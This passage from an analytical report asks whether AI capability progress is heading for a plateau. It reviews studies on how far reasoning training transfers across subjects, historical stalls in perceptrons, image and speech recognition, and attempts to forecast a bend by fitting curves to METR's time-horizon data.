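An average correlation can hide pairs of tasks whose scores are barely related. In Krakauer's data, scores on HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, although few models had scores on both. Similarly, within science, the leading models score almost the same on GPQA but differ widely on Terminal-Bench Science.

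Similar tasks can also improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of progress. Three of them sped up when reasoning models appeared: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

A single straight line best described progress on the fourth, WeirdML. WeirdML also tests programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

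In early 2026, a programmer working under WeirdML's conditions might reasonably have said that reasoning models had not changed the pace of progress, while one with ordinary tools would have disagreed. Both could have been right about their own work, even though they used the same models.

### Whether reasoning training carries over

Reasoning training is a good test of premise 4, because developers do most of it on mathematics and code. If the gains carry over to law or conversation, a slowdown in mathematics matters there too. Otherwise, both the gains and the limits apply mainly to mathematics, code and similar tasks.

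In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that gains in one subject carried over little to others. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models before and after such training. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Because the 18 models differed in many ways, the team then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Gains in mathematics and code carried over to each other but not to law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects, however, improved results in mathematics and code.

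The training method may matter as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that most of the 20 or so open models they examined failed to transfer their gains in mathematics to other areas. They then trained one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers it produced itself, and the other trained it to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

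Reinforcement learning raised the model's average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8 per cent, and imitation raised it to 49.8. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2, while imitation lowered it to 21.1. The benefit from reinforcement learning on these tests is less clear than the harm from imitation, because more than half of the rise came from a single test of questions about conversations, and the score for following instructions barely changed.

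*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the training questions and the reward separately. Each run trained a raw pretrained model with four billion parameters on 5,000 questions of one kind. In some runs a program checked the final answer, and in others a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences) scored the whole response. In the results below, the first two columns cover mathematics and programming. The last two cover open-ended conversation, where another language model judged how often the answers beat those of an older system.

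| Questions and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone greatly improved conversation scores, and training on conversation alone improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But when training used checked answers, conversation scores levelled off early. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checked answers, reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Changing both the questions and the reward roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score. A second judge gave much lower scores throughout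 but ranked the models it rescored in nearly the same order.

The studies conflict even about closely related subjects. In the table above, training on mathematics raised scores on short programming tasks, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training made coding worse, though it raised puzzle scores from about 9 to 24 per cent. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games barely learned to play them but improved at algebra by 21.8 per cent.

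The results probably conflict partly because the studies started from different models. Yin and colleagues and Huan and colleagues ran their main experiments on raw pretrained models, which may contain a lot of knowledge that doesn't yet show up in their answers. Almost any training could bring that knowledge out and improve performance across subjects. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained to reason step by step, so less of this gain was left. If so, broad transfer is partly a one-time gain, and later gains should stay closer to the subjects covered in training.

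All three teams ran their controlled experiments on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems, for which the evidence is indirect. The three measures that Epoch AI found to be accelerating are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

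## Whether a limit on one method applies to the whole field

Premise 5 is that a limit on today's methods will also apply to the methods that replace them. AI's history includes several tests of this, because researchers have often run into the limits of a method and, in one famous case, proved that a limit existed.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt showed that it could learn any task that some setting of its weights could perform. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied which tasks those were in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

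One task beyond the simplest perceptron is exclusive-or, which means outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are v and w and the threshold is t, the perceptron has to meet four conditions:

- Neither input on, output 0: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, output 1: v > t
- Only the second on, output 1: w > t
- Both on, output 0: v + w ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives v + w > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so v + w > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions, however long the training lasts.

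Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose both input weights are 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the extra unit subtracts 2 from the total when both inputs are on. The total is then 1 when one input is on, which gives an output of 1, and 0 when both are on, which gives an output of 0.

The book's main results concern a larger machine, in which a layer of fixed units processes an image and a perceptron adds up their weighted outputs. Minsky and Papert assumed that each unit receives input from only a small part of the image. They then considered parity, the task of telling whether the number of dark points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity for two points.

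Suppose each unit takes input from at most k of the image's n points. Averaging the machine's total over every rearrangement of the points gives a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of dark points. To compute parity, the average has to cross the threshold each time that number rises by one, n times in all, but such a polynomial can cross a fixed level at most k times. So at least one unit has to take input from the whole image. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had an image of 400 points and 512 units that each took input from at most 40 points, so it could not have computed parity even with a million more such units.

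Scaling cannot remove this ceiling on the method, but the ceiling applies only to machines that meet the proof's assumptions. A machine with another trainable layer does not meet them.

### How a theorem about one design discredited a field

Researchers knew before 1969 that extra layers would remove the limit. A 1961 review used exclusive-or as its example and noted that networks with several layers could compute any such function. But nobody had a reliable way to train the inner layers. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly and failed, and by the mid-1960s had turned to adaptive filters, which can remove echoes from telephone lines. Another Californian group moved to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966.

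Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, later explained his theory of funding, which applied premise 2 to research budgets. He thought that any programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of its total progress within a few years, and the rest very slowly.

Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took their book to show that neural networks as a whole were not worth pursuing. Rosenblatt could not get funding for a large project, and he died in 1971, which left few people to test the judgement.

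In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how to adjust every weight, including those in the inner layers. Minsky and Papert responded in their 1988 edition that little of significance had changed, and predicted that networks trained by this kind of gradual adjustment would not scale up. Developers now train the largest language models this way. The theorem still holds, but both forecasts about later networks were wrong.

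The book did not cause the decline by itself, since much of the field had already dispersed. In *One AI or Many?*, on Daily Papert, Papert described the standard history, in which he has a role, as a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale.

### Image recognition before and after 2012

From 2010 to 2017, research teams competed to classify photographs from a collection called ImageNet into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winning results up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

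| Year | Winning error rate | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Deep neural network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Deep neural network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the 2012 winner. The other five teams that year had error rates of 26.2 to 34.5 per cent, so none beat the previous year's winner. The comparison is rough because the organisers changed the categories between years, and two years is a short time to establish a plateau. The slow progress in object detection before 2012 is better evidence that the older methods had stalled.

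*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three pioneers of deep learning, including Hinton, who wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" AlexNet's type of network before 2012. In 2013, most of the 24 teams in the ImageNet contest used that type of network. In 2015, the winning error rate fell below that of a trained human, about 5 per cent. The organisers ended the contest after 2017 because there was little left for it to measure.

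### Speech recognition from 1995 to 2021

Speech researchers measure the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. For many years, their standard test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews the test's history up to the paper's own result.

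| Year | Word error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% |
| 2000 | 19.3% |
| 2004 | 15.2% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2016 | 6.6%, then 5.8% |
| 2017 | 5.5% |

The figures for 1995 and 2004 come from other test recordings, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

Between 2004 and 2015, some observers drew the inference this report examines. Fortner (2010), in *Rest in Peas*, declared that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 per cent, and that adding data or computing power made no difference. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere. Since people had expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, Fortner concluded that the prospect of AI arriving soon had faded too. A post on Econlib (2010) cited the plateau as further evidence against optimistic forecasts of AI. One reader replied that the Switchboard curve in the essay had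 simply ended in 2002, while another curve on the original chart showed improvement until 2004.

The essay was largely right about the method. Speech systems of the time modelled each sound with a mixture of bell-shaped curves, and their progress had slowed. The next year, Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced those mixtures with a deep network and cut the error rate on a set of phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The improvement came from a type of model that researchers had known for decades, although Fortner had expected any way forward to require an understanding of human cognition.

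Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported a word error rate of 5.8 per cent on the Switchboard benchmark in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), against 5.9 for professional transcribers. IBM's researchers disputed the human figure in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), writing that machines had not yet matched people on Switchboard and that parity was "a distant dream" for calls between friends and relatives. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021), Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury judged that their latest system had practically reached the limit of the benchmark.

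### Where Lighthill and Dreyfus were right

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. His central criticism was that AI programs ran into combinatorial explosion. Many of them solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step. With ten options per step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and 10^20 sequences of twenty. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to check every twenty-step sequence, and one a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

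Lighthill was right that search programs worked on toy problems and would not scale up to realistic ones by search alone. British funding shrank after his report. But the rapid growth in the computation required did not determine how far search could go. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. The limit on search alone also did not apply to search combined with learning. In Go, where the number of possible move sequences grows much faster than in chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth searching, and beat one of the best players in 2016.

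The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different criticism in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people rely on practical know-how that nobody can fully write down as rules, so programs built from explicit rules would fail outside narrow settings. Few people now dispute his judgement of those programs. Microsoft's MindNet project, which Fortner describes, tried to work out word meanings by tracing links between dictionary definitions. Microsoft shelved it in 2005 before it met that goal.

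Dreyfus also noticed that branches of AI tended to succeed quickly on simple tasks and then run into diminishing returns. He objected to researchers who treated the early success as a step towards intelligence. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Climbing a tree does reduce the distance to the moon, but it doesn't help anyone build a rocket.

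Whether this applies today depends on which ability current models are supposed to lack. Sutskever predicts that present methods will keep improving without ever learning as people do, which is similar to Dreyfus's view. The lack of improvement with practice on EBR-bench, the board-game test, is some evidence for this prediction. But the programs Dreyfus criticised each worked in one small domain, whereas a single language model now handles ordinary conversation, law and advanced mathematics. Success that broad is harder to dismiss as progress that can't lead to general capability, though it doesn't rule out a missing ability.

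Dreyfus's point also counts against premise 5. If early success with a method need not be progress towards general intelligence, then a later stall shows the limit of that method but is little evidence about whether general intelligence is attainable.

### Stalls that no successor ended

Some plateaus do last. In 2010, Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* replied that the essay on speech was like declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot fly at 1,000 miles per hour. Speech recognition soon improved, but airliners still cannot fly that fast.

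Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as a series of three or four technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one took over. The last stopped at about 3,500 km/h, which an American SR-71 spy plane reached in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown at about twice that speed in 1967. Alexander attributes the plateau to a lack of economic reason to develop the next technology. Satellites could take many of the photographs that fast spy planes had taken, and few airline passengers would pay for the fuel that supersonic flight requires. Concorde, which flew at around 2,200 km/h, retired in 2003.

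Processor speed is an example closer to AI. In 2010, a reader of Econlib observed that it had been flat for a few years because faster chips needed cooling systems that were too complex and expensive, and predicted that engineers would get past this "temporary bottle neck". They have made little progress. The speed of the fastest desktop processors rose more than a hundredfold in the two decades before 2005, to about 3.8 billion cycles a second, but reached only about 6 billion in the two decades after. Chip makers instead put more processors side by side, an arrangement that suits neural networks well. Computing as a whole therefore kept improving, even though the speed of individual processors rose little.

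Both cases show that a successor needs a good idea, a physically possible way to carry it out at a tolerable cost, and someone willing to pay for the result. AI developers have found money easily so far, but they would struggle to find it if customers decided that existing models were good enough.

### Which plateaus people remember

Perceptrons, image recognition and speech recognition are a biased sample of stalled technologies, because they are famous partly for having got past their plateaus. Suppose 100 technologies stalled and newer methods restarted progress in 20 of them. If histories cover all 20 but only 5 of the other 80, progress will have restarted in 80 per cent of the cases a reader finds, although the true figure is 20 per cent.

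The bias is hard to correct because people often stop measuring a technology once it stalls. The US agency that tested conversational speech recognition stopped in the 2000s, and Fortner thought hardly anyone had noticed. The record would have ended there if neural networks had not revived the subject.

The successes show that premise 5 can fail, but not how often it does. A fair estimate would start from a list of plateaus made before anyone knew how they ended, and would count fields, not methods. MindNet was a dead end, but computers eventually learned to tell which sense of a word a writer means, so MindNet isn't an example of a field reaching its limit.

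### Alexander's argument that the wait may be short

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) argues against expecting a long delay before a successor to language models arrives. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models will never reach general intelligence, as LeCun and Marcus maintain, and considers how long a replacement would take.

He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, to 2017. He then applies a rule of thumb that the wait for the next such advance will probably be about as long as the time since the last one. This gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as large as the Transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within five. He adds that if scaling stopped working, the leading laboratories would spend a few months trying ideas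 they already have "lying around". Progress would then resume where it left off, because the computing power it needs would already exist.

Alexander's estimate of the wait for the next breakthrough is the weakest part of his argument. His list of landmarks goes from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 straight to deep learning in 2010. Someone using his rule in 1977 would have expected to wait about ten more years, but the actual wait was 33. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the answer depends heavily on the starting date. The day after a breakthrough, the rule predicts another one almost at once. Alexander's better reason for optimism is that the number of researchers is growing and AI systems will soon join them. But most of the evidence that AI speeds up research concerns improvements to existing methods. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, AI agents mainly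 adjusted settings.

History supports the idea that successor methods are often known in advance, but they can remain unusable for a long time. Researchers knew in 1961 that extra layers would overcome the perceptron's limits. A popular training method arrived in 1986, and AlexNet in 2012, when researchers had far more labelled images and much faster chips. According to a comment on *the perceptron controversy*, the hardware for neural networks would probably have been unaffordable 20 years earlier. That obstacle is smaller today, which helps Alexander's case if the next method runs well on the chips and data developers already have. But a method that learns mainly from experience in the physical world might need data nobody has collected.

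One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that smaller laboratories should already be pursuing alternative methods, since they cannot afford to compete on scale. None has overtaken the leaders, which is some evidence that the available ideas are not ready. However, a good idea might show its advantage only in training runs that are too expensive for small laboratories.

A new method can start well behind the one it later replaces. Neural networks trailed other methods on most tasks for decades before deep networks cut speech recognition errors by a third in 2011 and won their first ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939 at roughly 600 km/h, when the record for propeller aircraft was already 755 km/h. A successor to language models might also begin well behind them, and developers would have to keep funding it while the older models performed better. Once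 a new method does win, researchers can switch to it quickly, as the ImageNet teams had by 2013.

The most serious objection is that a stall could drive away the money needed to end it. One commenter predicted that a stall in scaling would crash the economy and reduce AI investment to a small fraction of what it had been. Another replied that scaling had seemed to stall briefly in 2024 without a crash, and that demand for existing models would keep data centres busy, but conceded that a stall of several years would do damage. Unlike the perceptron researchers, who had no products to sell when their sponsors lost interest, AI companies have revenue that could pay for a months-long search for a new method. But a search as long as the one for a way to train inner layers would depend on investors' patience.

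## Whether a coming plateau can be read from past data

History shows that methods eventually stop producing gains, but not when this will next happen. Some researchers have tried to predict it by fitting an S-curve to past measurements of AI progress, then reading off when growth starts to slow and the level at which it will stop. This works well with data from after growth starts to slow, when much of the slowdown has already happened. With earlier data, the estimate of the final level is close to a guess.

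### Two S-curves with the same start

The usual S-curve is the logistic:

h = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the curve's final height, r is its early growth rate, and m is the date of the bend, when the curve reaches half its final height. After the bend, each period adds less than the one before.

Long before the bend, the exponential term is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, so h is very nearly K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). Early data therefore determine r and the product K × e^(−rm), but not K and m separately. A curve that levels off twice as high and bends one doubling time later starts almost identically.

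The table below shows an invented measure that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period.

| Period | Top of 100 | Top of 1,000 | No top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 100 | 970 | 32,768 |

The three columns agree to within 7 per cent up to period 3. The first curve bends between periods 6 and 7, and the second at about period 10.

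Even measurements that run right up to the bend may not show where a curve will level off. Suppose one curve levels off at 100 and another at 200, and the second grows 7 per cent more slowly at first and bends one and a half periods later. The second curve stays within about 10 per cent of the first from period 0 until the first one bends. With noise of 10 per cent, a forecaster could not tell which ceiling was right.

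The sign of a coming plateau is a falling proportional growth rate. On a logistic curve, this rate is r × (1 − h/K), where r is the early growth rate, h is the current level and K is the ceiling. The rate has fallen by a tenth when the curve is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, and by half when it is halfway there. A forecaster has to measure that fall to estimate K.

### METR's time horizon

Most attempts to fit AI progress use METR's time horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced it because benchmark scores say little about what a system can do in the real world. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t:

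p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon h is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Unlike a percentage score, h has no built-in maximum.

A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having even odds on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

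The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year, and that it may have grown faster since 2024. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, a LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put the recent rate at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

### A bend fitted to June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

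The date of the bend implies roughly where the curve will level off. The best models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the bend lies between those values, the curve levels off between three and four hours.

The two teams disagreed about the bend partly because they measured error differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing a two-minute horizon by half counts as much as missing a two-hour horizon by half. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple curve to the horizon itself, so missing a two-minute horizon by half adds 1 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by a tenth adds 188. Their curve therefore follows the last few models closely and is little affected by data from the first several years.

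Ge and colleagues measured an average squared error of 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen the logistic curve to minimise that error, and METR had not chosen its exponential that way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

Growth near the supposed bend also looks steady. The horizon rose by 49 per cent from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August, while doubling every seven months would have raised it by 44 per cent. METR rejects the logistic curve because it sees no sign that growth has slowed, and warns that fitting only the left side of such a curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

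### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it offers a reason for a plateau. It divides a model's ability into a base, which comes mostly from pretraining, and reasoning, which comes from later training:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

The constants c₁ and c₂ set the size of each contribution, and a model without reasoning training has a reasoning term of zero. In the main version, base and reasoning each follow a separate logistic curve over time. The two are multiplied because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. The fitted base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning curve reaches its own on 6 June 2026.

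A theorem in the paper shows how a process like this could look exponential for years. It concerns the product of k logistic curves that rise equally fast but bend at evenly spaced dates. Before the first bend, all k curves grow exponentially, so the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. After the first curve bends, it is nearly flat, but the other k − 1 are still rising. The product keeps growing almost exponentially until the last curve bends, and then it levels off.

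With three curves and widely spaced bends, each unit of time multiplies the product by about 20 before the first bend, by 7 between the first and second, and by 3 between the second and third. After the third bend, the product hardly grows. Under the theorem, then, the growth rate falls each time a component runs out, and the line on a logarithmic chart would become less steep well before the end. METR's line, however, became steeper after 2024. The fitted model can produce this because reasoning enters late and has its own speed, but the theorem doesn't support that part of the model.

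The number of components is also an assumption. With only two, a plateau is certain once growth in both has started to slow, and a third would postpone it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts a plateau unless another advance as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave the question of whether to expect one to people who know the field. They present the work as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and write that they do not aim to establish "a rigorous forecast of our own". The conference version, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* but includes the same caveat.

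### What METR measured next

The simple curve, with its top of three to four hours, soon ran into trouble.

| Model | METR published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

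METR had published its figure for Opus 4.5 before Ge and colleagues' paper came out, but the model is not among the 15 in the paper. That figure alone would not have refuted the curve, because the true value could have been below the curve's top. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* gives the figure's 95 per cent confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Opus 4.6 was harder to reconcile with the curve. METR added it to the chart eleven days after the paper's date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound is above the curve's top. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, but that change is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

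The exponential forecasts were too low as well. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a low estimate of 15 hours and a high estimate of 40. Two months later, she thought this prediction was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The second model has held up longer because its projection nearly matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending GPT-5's horizon with a seven-month doubling time puts both at six or seven hours by then. A logistic curve less than doubles after its bend, so once both components have bent, the horizon can rise less than fourfold. It would then stay below about 30 hours unless a new component appeared.

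That limit has been hard to test with METR's chart. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do, though the results looked roughly on trend. Anyone who saw only the chart might have mistaken the lack of higher readings for a plateau.

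*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against the second model, although four and a half months is a short time for the two projections to separate.

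The update also included work that requires judgement, where models did worse. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This poor performance is compatible with a limit, but one set of results can't show whether the models have stopped improving at these tasks or have only just begun to.

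### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Ge and colleagues judged their curves by how well they matched past data. Epoch AI used a stricter test in its April study, which found that progress sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizon and a mathematics index, but not on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early models only, used each to predict the scores of models from the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. A curve that merely follows the noise in old data predicts new scores badly.

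For the three measures that sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and then rises more steeply. On METR's measure, the lines are fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steeper line means faster exponential growth. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

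The study cannot settle whether a plateau is coming, because none of the eight curves it fits levels off. They range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Two of them could have shown a slowdown, since they allow a second line less steep than the first, but on the three accelerating measures a steeper second line fitted the data better. This is good evidence against a slowdown in programming and mathematics before April 2026.

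Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" is a loose label for its split. Within the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and written-out reasoning. The data do not show which of these changes caused the acceleration, or which would have to stop producing gains for the acceleration to end.

### What equal jumps in time horizon mean

A chart of time horizons gives every doubling the same height, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal distances on the chart represent equal gains in ability. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from 26 AI systems' results on 228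 tasks.

On average, task difficulty for these systems hardly changed as task length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, the straight line was about right. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid rise in the GPT-4 period came from horizons passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

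Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their own estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, fell almost exactly on METR's original chart. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability well even where they measure task length poorly.

The finding makes a future bend in the trend harder to interpret. Longer tasks might include another stretch where extra hours add little difficulty, or one where each extra hour adds an unusual amount. Steady progress through a stretch of the second kind would look like a plateau. The data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed cannot rule this out, because the longest tasks included take about 30 hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

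The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are. The analysis could not test this.

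In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) objects that the whole chart describes unusually tidy work. He compared horizons at 80 per cent reliability with figures from inside two companies. For the same models, horizons estimated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

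METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, so AI can be much less capable in one field and still improve there just as fast. Slower growth on real work would matter more, because the chart would then overstate the pace of progress on the work employers care about. But four months at one company is too little to establish a trend, let alone a ceiling.

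### Lindy's law

If fitted curves can't locate the bend, a forecaster might instead use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Alexander used it to estimate the wait for a successor to language models, and in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, he applies it to the trend in AI progress.

He explains it with geysers. If a sign beside a geyser says that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor would be very lucky to see an eruption in the next hour. If the sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance is good.

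The formula follows from assuming that the visitor arrives at a random moment. Let u be the fraction of the trend's life that has already passed, which is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted t years will last t/u years in all. It has less than s years left if u is greater than t/(t + s), and the chance of that is:

s/(t + s)

Alexander dates the period of rapid scaling from 2019, so the trend has lasted seven years. The chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent, and the chance that it ends within the next seven is 50 per cent. He admits that he doesn't know what the underlying assumption about probabilities means in the case of AI.

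As with the wait for a successor, the result depends heavily on the start date. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 gives 14 years of progress and a 13 per cent chance that the trend ends within two more years. Counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, gives less than two years as of when Alexander wrote, and the chance rises to about 55 per cent. Both dates are defensible because they mark the start of different trends.

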